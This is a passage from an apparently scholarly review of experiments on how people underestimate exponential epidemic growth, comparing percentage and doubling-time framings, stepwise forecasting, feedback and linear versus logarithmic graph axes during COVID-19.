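The same students also forecast the number of cases after 30 days of growth at 26 per cent a day, starting from 974. Their median answer was 15,000, while the correct answer is almost exactly a million. A second group answered the same questions with growth stated as a doubling time, eight days for the slow disease and three for the fast one. Two more groups, one for each wording, estimated how long the country would take to reach a million cases. Everyone also judged how much the country would gain from measures, such as distancing, that slowed the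 fast disease to the pace of the slow one.

The table gives the median answers. The percentages in brackets are the shares of students who underestimated the growth or, in the last two rows, the benefit of slowing it.

| Question | Correct answer | Told a daily percentage | Told a doubling time |
|---|---|---|---|
| Cases after 30 days, slow growth | about 13,000 | 5,000 (65%) | 15,000 (41%) |
| Cases after 30 days, fast growth | about 1 million | 15,000 (90%) | 256,000 (67%) |
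| Days to reach 1 million, slow growth | 80 | 90 (54%) | 80 (28%) |
| Days to reach 1 million, fast growth | 30 | 30 (42%) | 30 (21%) |
| Infections avoided in 30 days | about 985,000 | 8,600 (94%) | 82,000 (87%) |
| Days gained before 1 million cases | 50 | 60 (44%) | 50 (36%) |

Giving students the doubling time greatly improved their forecasts for the fast disease, but the median forecast of 256,000 was still only about a quarter of the correct number. Rounding 974 up to 1,000 and doubling it eight times gives 256,000, but 30 days contain ten doublings. The median for the slow disease is also close to a whole number of doublings, four, when the correct number is 3.75. Many of these students may have counted doublings in their heads and lost track of one or two. Using the daily growth rate instead requires calculating 1.26^30, which probably nobody did in their head.

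In their second paper on the experiment, Schonger and Sele suggest that people convert growth rates to doubling times themselves with the rule of 72, which divides 72 by the percentage growth rate. For 9 per cent the rule correctly gives eight days. For 26 per cent it gives 2.8 days instead of three, and over 30 days that small error produces a forecast of about 1.8 million cases, which is still much closer to the true figure than 15,000.

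### Which formula fits the answers

Schonger and Sele present the formulas of Wagenaar and Sagaria, Stango and Zinman, and Levy and Tasoff but don't fit any of them to the students' answers. The published medians allow a rough check of how well the formulas fit.

Extending the first day's increase in a straight line gives 3,600 cases for the slow disease and 8,600 for the fast one. The group that saw percentages gave higher median forecasts, 5,000 and 15,000 respectively, so the typical student in that group expected some acceleration.

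Neither Levy and Tasoff's formula nor Stango and Zinman's can produce both of these medians with a single parameter value. Levy and Tasoff's formula is a weighted average of the straight line and the true exponential, and the weight on the exponential would have to be 15 per cent for the slow disease and less than 1 per cent for the fast one. Stango and Zinman's formula only shrinks the exponent, and students would have to use 63 per cent of it for the slow disease and 39 per cent for the fast one.

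Wagenaar and Sagaria's formula has two adjustable numbers, so it is bound to fit each group's two medians, but the groups need different values of β, the share of the exponent that people take into account. β is about 0.25 for the students who saw percentages, close to the 0.20 typical when people had to find the growth rate in a row of numbers, and about 0.65 for the students who saw doubling times. The extra multiplier α is similar in the two groups, at about 2.7 and 2.8. On this reading, doubling times made students more sensitive to how fast the disease was spreading, whereas better forecasters in the early experiments mostly gave larger numbers overall. Two medians per group are weak evidence for this conclusion, and fitting the formula to each student's answers would test it properly.

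### Days instead of cases

When students estimated a time instead of a count, the median answers were close to correct, even for those who had seen only a percentage. Straight-line extrapolation can't explain this, because if the country added about 253 cases a day (26 per cent of 974), it would need almost 11 years to reach a million.

Timmers and Wagenaar found something similar in 1977. Students in their experiment estimated quite accurately how long a falling series would take to reach a given level. In both experiments, people could probably guess the rough size of the answer. A student living through the Swiss lockdown would expect an epidemic to take weeks or months to reach a million people, but had no similar basis for estimating the number of cases after 30 days. The correct answer for the fast disease was also exactly one month, an obvious guess for someone who didn't know how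 to calculate it. Repeating the experiment with other starting numbers would show how much this coincidence helped the students.

The shares in the table also make answers to the time question look slightly better than they were, because Schonger and Sele count only errors that underestimate how fast the disease spreads. A student who thought the fast disease would reach a million cases in ten days does not count as biased. If students had guessed at random around the right answer, about half would have erred in each direction. Only 21 per cent counted as biased, and many of the others could have been exactly right or expected the disease to spread too fast.

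At the end of the experiment, students saw the fast-growth question again and said how they thought most others had answered it. Among those who had forecast a count, 83 per cent of the percentage group and 91 per cent of the doubling-time group expected the others' answers to be too low. Schonger and Sele conclude that awareness of exponential growth bias doesn't prevent it. However, a student can expect other people to get a question wrong while trusting their own answer. In each of the two groups that estimated a time, 66 per cent expected the others' answers to be too long, but only 42 per cent of answers in one group and 21 per cent in the other were. Many students seem to have known that people underestimate epidemics without knowing which questions lead to that error.

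Students did worst when they had to judge how many infections the measures would prevent. The correct answer is the difference between the fast and slow forecasts, but most students gave a smaller number than their own two forecasts implied. Their answers depended heavily on the order of the questions. Among students who saw this question first, each additional case of difference between their forecasts raised the estimate of infections avoided by an average of 0.37 in the percentage group and 0.14 in the doubling-time group. Among students who had already made both forecasts, and so could subtract one from the other, the figures were 0.69 and 0.81, much closer to the correct value of 1.

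### Growth from one infected person

News reports often describe contagion by how many people each patient infects, and forecasts from such descriptions can be even lower. In *Coronavirus Perceptions and Economic Anxiety*, Fetzer, Hensel and colleagues surveyed a broadly representative sample of 1,006 Americans on 16 March 2020. Participants imagined a disease that one person has on day one. Each newly infected person passes it to two healthy people and then stops being contagious, so three people have caught it by day two. New infections double every day, so the total reaches 31 people on day 5, 1,023 on day 10 and about 1.05 million on day 20.

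The median answers were 16, 30 and 60. They are almost exactly three times the number of days, and the last is too low by a factor of more than 17,000. None of the forecasts from real case counts followed a straight line so closely for so long. Perhaps many people took the three infections by day two as a daily rate and multiplied, although Fetzer and colleagues did not ask people how they got their answers.

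Participants' forecasts varied widely around the median. Fetzer and colleagues used an algorithm to sort participants into three groups by the similarity of their answers. About 65 per cent gave roughly linear forecasts, 16 per cent gave roughly exponential ones, and the rest were in between. The exact shares depend partly on the researchers' choice to use three groups. People over 65 and people with more education or higher incomes tended to be more accurate.

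Podkul, Vittert and colleagues (2020), in *The Coronavirus Exponential*, tested forecasts of steady and exponential growth in a survey of 2,312 American adults that began in late March. Half of them read that ten people were newly diagnosed every day and had to say how many would be diagnosed after ten days. Seventy-three per cent of this group correctly answered 100. The others read that each infected person also spread the disease to ten new patients the following day. Podkul and colleagues counted ten billion as the correct answer, and nine out of ten respondents gave a lower figure. Ten billion was more than the world's population in 2020, so even people who capped their answer at that population were counted as underestimating.

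The same survey tested whether people could recognise exponential growth without calculating anything. Participants read about a joke spreading by text message and chose one of three lines on a graph. When everyone who received the joke sent it to two new friends the next day, 57 per cent chose the correct, steepest curve. When one person sent it to two new friends every day, 46 per cent chose the straight line, which was correct, and 26 per cent chose the steepest curve, about 31 percentage points fewer than in the first version. Podkul and colleagues conclude that most people understand the nature of exponential growth even if they can't calculate it. This seems generous, since there were only three options and more than two in five people picked a wrong one.

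A follow-up survey suggests that asking for a time instead of a count doesn't help everybody. In *Understanding Exponential Growth Amid Pandemic*, Podkul, DeLuca and colleagues (2020) surveyed 6,880 people in Chile, China, Italy and the United States. Participants imagined a city of a million people in which one person catches flu and infects two others on the first day, after which each infected person infects two more a day on average. They chose from seven options how long the whole city would take to catch it. The researchers counted three weeks as correct, and 13 per cent of Americans, 14 per cent of Chileans, 18 per cent of Chinese participants and 22 per cent of Italians chose it. Random guessing would have been correct about 14 per cent of the time.

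The scoring of this question is doubtful. If everyone already infected keeps infecting two more people every day, the total triples daily and passes a million on day 13, so two weeks is the better answer. Three weeks is correct only if people stop spreading the flu after a day, as in the survey by Fetzer and colleagues. Accepting both answers raises the share of correct answers to between 21 and 31 per cent, but between 49 and 61 per cent chose two months or longer.

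These participants did much worse than the Swiss students who estimated a time. Not all of them were students, and their problem was also harder, because they had to work out a growth rate from a description of contagion before they could compound it. The Swiss students were given the rate, half of them as a doubling time.

### Remembered counts and a warning

*Correcting misperceptions of exponential coronavirus growth increases support for social distancing* reports three studies that Lammers and colleagues ran with Americans on Mechanical Turk in the second half of March 2020. The first study measured perceptions of past growth rather than forecasts. Participants guessed the total number of American cases on each of the previous five days, from 17 to 21 March. Their guesses were too high for the first three days and too low for the last two, so they underestimated the growth by 45.7 per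 cent.

Lammers and colleagues interpret this as exponential growth bias, but poor memory could produce the same pattern. Someone who only roughly remembered that week's numbers might give a similar figure for every day, which would be too high at the start and too low at the end, even if they had no view about how the virus spreads. Conservatives underestimated the growth more than liberals did. Lammers and colleagues connect this with President Trump's early remarks playing down the virus, but the study didn't measure whether participants had heard them.

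In the second study, new participants guessed the totals for 17 to 23 March. Half of them first read a short warning that many people wrongly think the virus spreads at a steady pace, and that the number of American patients "doubles and keeps doubling every three days". Those who read it made guesses that curved upwards more sharply, though still less steeply than the actual counts. The warning included both a caution about the error and the doubling time, so it is unclear from this study which of them helped. The Swiss students' answers suggest that the caution alone would have done little, since most of them already expected other people to underestimate.

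### Forecasting in steps

In the third study, all participants read the current number of American infections, learned that it was doubling every three days, and forecast the number 15 days later. Fifteen days contain five doublings, so the correct answer is 2⁵, or 32, times the starting number. Someone who instead added the first three days' increase five times would get only six times the starting number.

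Half the participants went straight to the final estimate. The others first estimated the numbers for four dates in between, three days apart, and their final estimates were on average 173 per cent higher (about 2.7 times as high). If these stepwise estimates had been exactly right, the direct estimates would have been just under 12 times the starting number.

Jäckle and Ettensperger (2021), in *Boosting the Understanding and Approval of Anti‐Corona Measures*, repeated this study in November 2020 with German students on introductory political science courses. The researchers expected less bias because most of the students had recently studied mathematics at school and had heard about exponential growth in the news for months. All the students read that the United States had about 25,000 confirmed infections on 22 March and 50,000 on 25 March, and estimated the total for 9 April. Continued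 doubling every three days would give 1.6 million. Final estimates were 142 per cent higher in the group that worked in steps.

Two differences between the German groups make this result harder to interpret. Only the students who worked in steps read that the easiest way to make the estimate was to double the number every three days. The others had to notice the doubling themselves and decide whether it would continue. It did not, and the American total was only about 506,000 on 10 April. A student who remembered that the epidemic had slowed, or who allowed for the lockdowns, would have had a good reason to give a figure much lower than 1.6 million.

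*Exponential Growth Bias in the Prediction of COVID-19 Spread and Economic Expectation*, by Banerjee and Majumdar, reports a trial that provides a third comparison. Participants had to work out the growth rate from three counts for an unnamed country, so the steps could help only with the compounding.

| Experiment | What people knew about the growth | Steps | Increase in the mean final forecast |
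|---|---|---|---|
| Lammers and colleagues | Doubling time of three days | Five of three days | 173% |
| Jäckle and Ettensperger | Two counts, three days apart (those using steps also read that they should double) | Five of three days | 142% |
| Banerjee and Majumdar | Three counts, five days apart | Five of five days | 257% |

All three experiments compare means, which can exaggerate the benefit of steps. Suppose half of a group multiplies by 1.5 at each step and half by 2.5. Their average multiplier is 2, which would give 32 times the starting number after five steps, but their mean forecast is about 53 times. Compounding turns modest differences between people into a few very large forecasts, which raise the mean.

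Careless answers can have a similar effect. Jäckle and Ettensperger reanalysed the data from Lammers and colleagues and found that many participants gave unrealistically high estimates even for the first few dates. They suspect that 10 to 15 per cent had not read the questions properly or had answered at random. Random answers would raise the mean, because forecasts have no upper limit. The German data didn't show this problem, yet steps still raised the estimates by a similar amount, so careless answers are unlikely to explain the whole effect.

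### Feedback and a forecast range

Banerjee and Majumdar's other groups also forecast in steps. Some groups received feedback after each forecast, either as numbers or on a graph. Others saw a model's range before each forecast and were told that the actual count had a 90 per cent chance of falling inside it. Each group had between 121 and 137 people.

Bias here is the share of the actual 25-day increase that the final forecast missed. It averaged 0.94 for people who made a single forecast, 0.77 for those who worked in steps, 0.01 with numerical feedback, 0.00 with graphical feedback and 0.04 with the model's range. Compared with a single forecast, and after adjustment for characteristics such as age, income and education, steps alone reduced the bias by 0.18, numerical feedback by 0.92, graphical feedback by 0.94 and the range by 0.85.

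These figures don't quite agree with the mean forecasts in the same paper. Banerjee and Majumdar report a mean forecast of 495,668 for the group with numerical feedback, which implies a bias of 0.11 against the actual count of 556,676. The means for the other two groups imply biases of 0.10 and 0.14. The reduction is very large either way, but the claim that feedback eliminated the bias depends on which figures are right.

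By the end, people with feedback had only five days of growth left to forecast, so their average bias over the five-day steps is a better guide. It was 0.36 with numerical feedback, 0.35 with graphs and 0.47 with the model's range, so they still missed between a third and a half of the growth in a typical step. The figure without feedback was 1.48, but the comparison isn't fair because those participants started each new step from their own earlier forecast, so a shortfall in the first step carried over into all the others.

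The range may also have been better than a health agency could produce. Banerjee and Majumdar seem to have fitted their model to the full series, including counts that participants had not yet seen, whereas an agency would have to produce its range without the later counts.

### Support for distancing

Two of the experiments by Lammers and colleagues provide evidence that changing how people see an epidemic's growth also changes what they think should be done about it. Participants who read the warning supported social distancing more than those who didn't (*P* = 0.019), as did those who forecast in steps (*P* = 0.024). In the third study, a statistical analysis suggested that the higher forecasts accounted for the higher support. But the researchers randomly assigned the steps, not the forecasts, so they can't rule out that the steps influenced support in some other way.

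Jäckle and Ettensperger asked separately about four measures. Students who had worked in steps approved of contact restrictions about 0.8 points more on a ten-point scale, but their approval of closing restaurants, wearing masks and teaching partly online did not differ reliably from that of the other students. The difference for contact restrictions had a *P* value of 0.037 on one test and 0.013 on another. A strict correction for testing four measures would require a value below 0.0125, and both values were above that. The experiment had only 124 usable participants, so it could easily have missed small effects on the other measures.

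Surveys that only compare people with different levels of understanding give mixed results. In the study by Fetzer and colleagues, people who predicted faster growth for the invented disease thought the coronavirus crisis was more severe and worried more about the American economy, though not about their own finances. The links were weak. Podkul and colleagues found no relationship between choosing the right curve and worrying about catching COVID-19. In the four-country survey, people who were more worried about COVID-19 were more willing to wear masks or avoid crowds, but people who better understood how flu spreads were not.

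The four-country survey doesn't directly contradict the experiments, because understanding exponential growth in the abstract is different from having just written down a huge forecast for one's own country. Someone who has just done that might well support stricter measures for a while. Neither Lammers and colleagues nor Jäckle and Ettensperger report asking participants again later, and neither experiment measured what people did.

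Banerjee and Majumdar let participants invest up to 50 cents of real money in the unnamed country's stock market. On average, participants invested 45 cents after a single forecast, 31 cents at the last decision when working in steps, and between 15 and 19 cents with feedback or the model's range. Larger forecasts may have made participants cautious, but the choices also differed between groups. People who made a single forecast were investing for 25 days, while the last decision in the other groups covered only five days and followed three earlier decisions.

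### Understanding or arithmetic

Steps seem to help mainly by reducing the arithmetic people have to do. In the experiments by Lammers and colleagues and by Jäckle and Ettensperger, each step was one doubling time long, so participants only had to double the number they had just written down. Someone could do this correctly five times without any sense of how large the final number would be. The layout also showed participants how many doublings there were, which the Swiss students had to keep track of themselves.

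Banerjee and Majumdar's results suggest the same. The mean forecast of those who worked in steps corresponds to multiplying by about 1.9 at each step, when the correct multiplier was about 2.6. Working in steps helped them compound the rate they had in mind, but that rate was still too low. This may also be why steps made no difference to the exponent in the number-series experiments of the 1970s, where people mainly had difficulty judging the growth rate.

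Jäckle and Ettensperger acknowledge that the steps may instead work by hinting that the process is exponential. They consider this unlikely because by November 2020 nearly everyone had heard that the virus spread exponentially. But people who have heard this may still not think of doubling when they see two numbers, and the instructions for the steps in this experiment explicitly told participants to double. All participants in the third study by Lammers and colleagues knew the doubling time, so a hint is a weaker explanation there.

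Difficult arithmetic can't fully explain these errors, though, because 90 per cent of the Swiss students who saw a growth rate of 26 per cent guessed too low. If difficulty were the only cause, about as many should have guessed too high as too low. These students lacked a sense of how large the answer should be, which a column of rapidly growing numbers might give people.

None of these experiments tested whether forecasting in steps teaches people about exponential growth. To test this, researchers would need to have people forecast one outbreak in steps, then make a single forecast for another outbreak with a different starting count and doubling time. These people should do better than a group that had never used steps if they had learned something about exponential growth, and make the same errors as that group if the steps had only helped with the arithmetic.

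## Graphs with linear and logarithmic axes

People who forecast in steps still have to do some of the compounding themselves. A graph with a logarithmic vertical axis could remove that need, because it shows steady exponential growth as a straight line, which people are good at continuing. News outlets used these graphs widely in 2020, but experiments have produced conflicting results on whether they help people forecast.

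### From a curve to a straight line

Equal distances represent equal differences in case numbers on an ordinary (linear) axis, and equal multiples on a logarithmic axis. Suppose a count starts at 100 and doubles every week. On a logarithmic axis where each doubling takes up one centimetre, the week-five count of 3,200 is five centimetres above the start. On a linear axis with 200 one centimetre above 100, it is 31 centimetres above the start.

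If *N*(*t*) = *N*₀*g*^*t*, where *g* is the growth factor, then log *N*(*t*) = log *N*₀ + *t* log *g*, which is a straight line with slope log *g*, so faster growth gives a steeper line. Robinson, Howard and VanderPlas (2024) point out in *Perception and Cognitive Implications of Logarithmic Scales for Exponentially Increasing Data* that early exponential growth looks almost flat on a linear axis, and the explosive part becomes obvious only late.

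Logarithmic axes have two drawbacks for forecasters. The point halfway between 100 and 1,000 stands for about 316, not 550, so someone can extend the line correctly and still write down the wrong number. If growth slows, the line flattens, so someone who extends it straight will forecast too many cases.

### Twenty graphs of invented outbreaks

In *Anticipating trajectories of exponential growth* (2021), Hutzler and colleagues asked 122 volunteers, recruited through social media in April 2020, to forecast from 20 graphs, each showing the first 20 days of an outbreak of a made-up virus. Participants had up to two minutes to type their best intuitive estimate of the number of cases on day 30. Beforehand, the researchers explained logarithmic scales and pointed out that the axes would vary.

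Each of the five outbreaks appeared on four graphs, with a vertical axis that was either linear or logarithmic and ended at either 1,000 or 10,000. The range up to 1,000 fitted the 20 days of data. The range up to 10,000 was like that of news charts that also show a country with a much larger outbreak, as many did with Italy in early 2020. On the linear axis up to 10,000, all the data lay in the bottom tenth of the graph.

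Daily growth slowed from 100 per cent at the start to between 22 and 29 per cent by day 30. For the slowest outbreak, the correct answer was still at least seven times the last count shown, and for the fastest it was at least twelve times.

| Average daily growth | Correct answer for day 30 | How the estimates compared |
|---|---|---|
| 31% | 2,000 | Close to correct on logarithmic axes, lower on both linear axes |
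| 34% | 4,000 | Too low on all axes, but less so on logarithmic ones |
| 36% | 6,000 | Lowest on the long linear axis, with no reliable difference between the other three |
| 37% | 8,000 | Lowest on the long linear axis; the short linear axis also did worse than the long logarithmic one |
| 38% | 10,000 | Lowest on the long linear axis (a borderline result), with no reliable difference between the other three |

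Hutzler and colleagues conclude that logarithmic graphs are superior, but for the three fastest outbreaks, people did about as well with a linear axis that fitted the data. The clearest advantage of the logarithmic axis is that its range didn't matter, so a chart can show a small outbreak beside a large one without making the small one look harmless.

The long linear axis gave poor results even though it had room for every correct answer, whereas the short one had room for none. Fansher and colleagues suggest that graphs should leave blank space above the last point. Some extra space may still help, but this much squashed the data.

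The estimates at 31 per cent may have been accurate partly because growth was slowing. Hutzler and colleagues acknowledge that people who tend to forecast too little growth find the task easier when growth rates are falling than when they are constant.

### Larger errors on logarithmic axes

Ryan and Evers came to the opposite conclusion in *Graphs with logarithmic axes distort lay judgments* (2020). In their Study 1A, 266 people on Mechanical Turk each saw either linear or logarithmic graphs of total reported cases in the United States, Singapore, Japan and Poland, and forecast the totals one, three, five and ten days ahead. 77 per cent of the forecasts were too low, and this share was almost the same for both axes.

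In Study 1B, 403 people forecast over the same horizons for an imaginary country where cases had followed an exact exponential for 25 days. This time 72 per cent of forecasts were too low (67 per cent with the linear axis and 77 per cent with the logarithmic one).

Ryan and Evers measured accuracy by absolute error, the size of a miss in either direction. To limit the influence of extreme answers, they replaced forecasts below the 5th percentile or above the 95th with the values at those percentiles. In this analysis, logarithmic axes raised the error by an estimated 14,000 cases in Study 1A and 900 in Study 1B.

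Ryan and Evers had preregistered a different analysis. They planned to limit only forecasts more than 2.5 standard deviations from the mean, and then compare the axes separately for each question. They found no significant difference in either study with that analysis. They argue that the plan was a mistake, because a few enormous forecasts made the standard deviation so large that the limit affected almost no forecasts, and because separate tests are less sensitive.

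Their concern about the enormous forecasts is reasonable, but the replacement analysis also has a weakness. Each person in Study 1A made 16 forecasts, and the model accounted for differences between countries but not between people. Like the model used by Fansher and colleagues, it may therefore make the result look more certain than it is. The difference in Study 1B was only just significant (*P* = 0.036) and might well disappear with a proper correction. In Study 1A, the difference disappeared when they squared the errors, which gives large misses more weight.

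Better evidence comes from their Study 2, in which 891 people forecast three days ahead for four countries. Ryan and Evers analysed each country separately, so nobody counted more than once in any test. Absolute errors were larger on logarithmic axes for all four countries (*P* < 0.0001 for each). A smaller experiment with 265 people also found larger errors on logarithmic axes, but the difference narrowly missed significance (*P* = 0.055). It seems fairly safe to conclude that logarithmic axes made these short-range forecasts less accurate.

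### Typical errors and scattered answers

Much of the disagreement could come from how the researchers measured error. Hutzler and colleagues expressed each estimate as a percentage of the correct answer and averaged the percentages, so high and low answers could cancel out, which can't happen in an average of absolute errors.

Whether people forecast more accurately from a linear or a logarithmic graph can depend on how accuracy is measured. Suppose the correct answer is 1,000. Two people with a linear graph forecast 700 and 800, and two with a logarithmic graph forecast 500 and 1,500. The logarithmic forecasts average exactly 1,000, while the linear forecasts average 750, which is 25 per cent too low. But each logarithmic forecast is off by 500, while the linear forecasts are off by 300 and 200.

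The results from Ryan and Evers look similar. Logarithmic axes did not consistently raise or lower forecasts. In Study 2, they raised the average forecast for three countries and lowered it for the fourth. Ryan and Evers say that absolute error mainly captured how much the answers varied. People may therefore make more scattered forecasts from logarithmic graphs without being more biased. Calculating absolute errors from Hutzler and colleagues' data would be an easy way to check whether their participants' answers were more scattered too.

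### Range, horizon, growth and briefing

The axis range explains another part of the conflict. Each graph in Studies 1A and 1B showed a single country, so the linear axis was presumably scaled to that country's data. The fairest comparison is therefore with Hutzler and colleagues' short-axis graphs, where the logarithmic version was clearly better only for the two slowest outbreaks.

The forecast horizon probably matters as well. Here are the average errors that Ryan and Evers report, with both axes combined.

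| Days ahead | Study 1A, mean forecast minus actual | Study 1B, mean forecast minus actual |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | −31,200 | −3,406 |
| 3 | −28,667 | −3,219 |
| 5 | −32,281 | −4,439 |
| 10 | −45,635 | −12,725 |

In Study 1A, about two thirds of the ten-day shortfall was already present in forecasts for the next day. One day leaves little time for growth, so many people had probably misread the latest total or answered carelessly. A one-day forecast mostly tests how well people read the graph, which is harder with logarithmic axes, while a ten-day forecast depends more on judging growth. If this explanation is right, the gap in absolute error between the axes should narrow at longer horizons, but Ryan and Evers don't report whether it did.

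Differences in the shape of growth explain the conflict less well. If anything, logarithmic axes should help most when growth is perfectly exponential, as it was in Study 1B, but forecasts made from them in that study were more often too low.

Shape may matter more in a third experiment, which Romano, Sotis and colleagues ran in April 2020 (*The scale of COVID-19 graphs affects understanding, attitudes, and policy preferences*, 2020). About 2,000 Americans saw a graph of total COVID-19 deaths in the United States up to 18 April, when there had been 39,014, and forecast the total a week later. The average forecast was 63,429 with a linear axis and 71,250 with a logarithmic one (Romano and Sotis, *People do not understand logarithmic graphs used to visualize COVID-19*, 2020). The actual total was 54,256, so both averages were too high.

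Romano and colleagues also forecast deaths with a standard statistical model that extends the recent trend in a straight line. It gave 55,791 deaths, with a 95 per cent range of 49,203 to 62,559. Deaths were no longer growing exponentially, so the right continuation was close to a straight line on the linear graph. On the logarithmic graph the line was bending, and anyone who ignored the bend would have forecast too many deaths. The published regressions imply that 41 per cent of forecasts from the linear graph fell within the model's range, compared with 30 per cent from the logarithmic graph.

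The remaining difference is that Hutzler and colleagues explained logarithmic scales to everyone, while Ryan and Evers describe no such explanation before the forecasts in Studies 1A and 1B. Many of their participants probably needed one. At the end of the experiment with 265 people, only 43 per cent could identify the main feature of a logarithmic graph, even after the researchers had explained both types.

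Numeracy also seems to matter. In Study 1B, each additional correct answer on a ten-question numeracy test was associated with a reduction of about 1,600 cases in absolute error, a bigger difference than the one between the axes. But no experiment has randomly assigned people to receive a briefing or not and then compared their forecasts on both kinds of axis.

### Reading a graph and continuing it

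In *Is my visualization better than yours?* (2023), Melnik-Leroy and colleagues suggest that linear and logarithmic axes suit different tasks. They tested this with 95 Lithuanian students, about half studying languages and half computer science. The students saw invented daily case counts for Spain, the Czech Republic and Finland on one graph, with either a linear or a logarithmic axis. The table gives the percentage of correct answers, except in the last row.

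| Task | Linear axis | Logarithmic axis |
|---|---|---|
| Read off Spain's count on one day | 86% | 42% |
| Say when Spain's cases rose more | 95% | 42% |
| Say how the gap between Spain and the Czech Republic changed | 93% | 54% |
| Say whether Czech cases would grow like Spain's or Finland's | 60% | 96% |
| Forecast Czech cases on day 10 (correct answer 640) | mean about 350 | mean about 1,100 |

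Many students read the logarithmic axis as if it were linear. When asked for the count halfway up between the labels 100 and 1,000, they often chose 500 instead of 300. Romano and colleagues found a similar problem with graphs of American deaths. They estimated from regressions that 84 per cent of people shown a linear graph, but only 41 per cent of those shown a logarithmic one, could tell which of two six-day periods had the larger increase.

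The logarithmic axis made it much easier to see that the Czech outbreak was following Spain's. On the linear axis, it looked more like Finland's smaller outbreak, and 40 per cent of students chose Finland.

Melnik-Leroy and colleagues conclude that linear axes are better for describing data and logarithmic axes for making predictions. The numerical forecasts don't support the claim about predictions. Forecasts from the linear graph were about 46 per cent too low on average, while those from the logarithmic graph were about 70 per cent too high (the mean of 1,100 was calculated from the published regression). The researchers argue that overestimating is often preferable in an epidemic. That may be true, but it concerns the consequences of errors, not the accuracy of the forecasts.

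Misreading the axis explains only part of the overshoot. On a logarithmic axis, 640 lies about four fifths of the way from 100 to 1,000. Someone who found the right position but read the axis as linear would answer about 825. The students must also have imagined the line too high, or a few very large answers must have raised the mean.

Asking people to draw their forecasts can separate these two kinds of error, because nobody has to turn a position into a number. In *Pandemics, Graphics, and Perception of Log Scales*, Robinson, Howard and Vanderplas (2022) showed people points that stopped halfway or three quarters of the way across a graph, and had them draw the rest of the trend with a mouse or on a tablet. The data grew by about 11 or 26 per cent per step. The axis made little difference at the slower rate. At the faster rate, people drew the trend somewhat too low on logarithmic axes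 and even lower on linear ones.

Logarithmic axes seem to help people continue a steep trend, but much of that benefit can disappear when they have to give a number. In another part of the same project, Robinson (2022) found in *Human perception of exponentially increasing data displayed on a log scale* that people rounded their answers or stayed close to convenient reference points when they read values from a graph. This made their estimates of large values on logarithmic axes less accurate.

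### Ways to improve the graph

After the first round of questions, Melnik-Leroy and colleagues gave the students a two-slide lesson. They explained that each main label on the logarithmic graph was ten times the one before, and added more labels and gridlines in between. The share of computer science students who read Spain's count correctly rose from 35 to 89 per cent. Among language students, it rose only from 50 to 58 per cent, although the two groups had not differed reliably before the lesson.

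Students with the linear graph also got extra labels and gridlines, along with advice to compare the size and timing of the three outbreaks. Computer science students raised their average forecast from 414 to 615, close to the correct 640, and language students raised theirs from 282 to 406.

It isn't clear what caused these improvements, because the lesson changed the graph and the instructions at the same time, and no group answered the questions again without the lesson. Students who are invited to revise their answers may suspect that the first ones were wrong.

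In *An extended logarithmic visualization improves forecasting accuracy for exponentially growing numbers* (2025), Engler, Hutzler and Hawelka found that adding small marks between the main labels on a logarithmic axis did not make forecasts more accurate. People did worst when the correct answer was midway between two labels. Recordings of their eye movements suggested that they had difficulty converting a position into a number, rather than simply overlooking the small marks.

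Changing the layout worked better. Engler and colleagues extended the horizontal axis to the forecast date and moved the vertical axis to the right, next to where the forecast would be. With this layout, people forecast more accurately and were more confident than with an ordinary logarithmic or linear graph. It gives readers room to continue the line and puts the labels closer to its end.

### Perceived threat

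Ryan and Evers and Romano and colleagues also asked how people felt about the epidemic. Their answers don't follow the forecasts closely.

In the experiment with 265 people, those who saw linear graphs rated the threat at 5.85 on a seven-point scale, against 5.67 for those who saw logarithmic ones. They also rated the growth as faster (5.3 against 4.5) and were slightly more in favour of strict government measures. Yet 76 per cent of their three-day forecasts were too low, compared with 61 per cent in the logarithmic group. Romano and colleagues found a similar mismatch between worry and forecasts, since people with the linear graph forecast fewer deaths but were, if anything, slightly more worried about the health crisis (*P* = 0.08 before adjustment). A steep curve may alarm people even if they don't expect the numbers to rise much further.

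The effects on intended behaviour are less consistent. Ryan and Evers found no difference between the linear and logarithmic groups when they asked in general terms about plans to wear masks or keep a distance. In Study 2, they asked whether people would do more or less than they were already doing, and those with logarithmic graphs gave lower answers.

Romano and colleagues report that people shown the linear graph supported business closures less strongly, wanted them to last longer and would wear masks less often. These differences are significant only after adjusting for other answers, including how well people understood the graph and how accurate their forecasts were, and not in a simple comparison of the two groups. Because the axis affected both understanding and accuracy, adjusting for them can create differences that the random assignment did not produce.

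Lower ratings on a logarithmic graph aren't necessarily mistakes. In several experiments, Ryan and Evers asked how the growth rate would change. For a country where growth was already slowing, "decrease" was a sensible answer, and a logarithmic graph makes the slowing easier to see. They also asked 384 people to rank three countries by how soon their cases would double, which has a correct answer, and people did no worse with logarithmic graphs than with linear ones.

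## Forty-two weeks of public forecasts through rising and falling waves

Most experiments on COVID-19 forecasts took place in the first months of 2020, when counts were rising. In their Study 1, Koo and colleagues collected weekly forecasts from members of the public for 42 weeks, while infections rose and fell in waves. In Study 2, they replicated the main findings with a hypothetical pandemic and artificial case series.

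Participants often damped trends, but how much depended on how the wave was developing. They expected rising infections to grow more slowly than they were growing, and falling infections to drop even faster than they were dropping. Koo and colleagues interpret this as optimism.

### Anchoring and optimism in a decline

Suppose weekly new cases rise by a quarter each week to 10,000, and later fall by a fifth each week to 6,400. The table shows what three forecasters would expect for the week after each of these counts.

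| Forecaster's method | Rising: 6,400, 8,000, 10,000 (next value 12,500) | Falling: 10,000, 8,000, 6,400 (next value 5,120) |
|---|---|---|
| Anchoring: start at the last count and make half the necessary adjustment | 11,250 | 5,760 |
| Optimism: continue the trend, then take off 10 per cent | 11,250 | 4,608 |
| Straight line: repeat the last change | 12,000 | 4,800 |

While cases are rising, the anchoring forecaster and the optimist both forecast too few cases. In the decline, the anchoring forecaster stays too close to 6,400 and forecasts too many, while the optimist still forecasts too few.

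Anchoring on the last value therefore can't fully explain what Koo and colleagues found, but it could still be part of the explanation. Someone who made three quarters of the necessary adjustment from the last value and then subtracted 8 per cent would forecast 10,925 in the rising series and 5,005 in the falling one. Both forecasts are too low, even though this person anchored each time.

Straight-line extrapolation is harder to rule out as an explanation, because it also gives forecasts that are too low in both the rise and the decline, without any optimism. In this example, its forecasts are only 4 per cent too low in the rise and 6 per cent too low in the decline. It could explain a slight shortfall in a gentle wave, but not a large shortfall.

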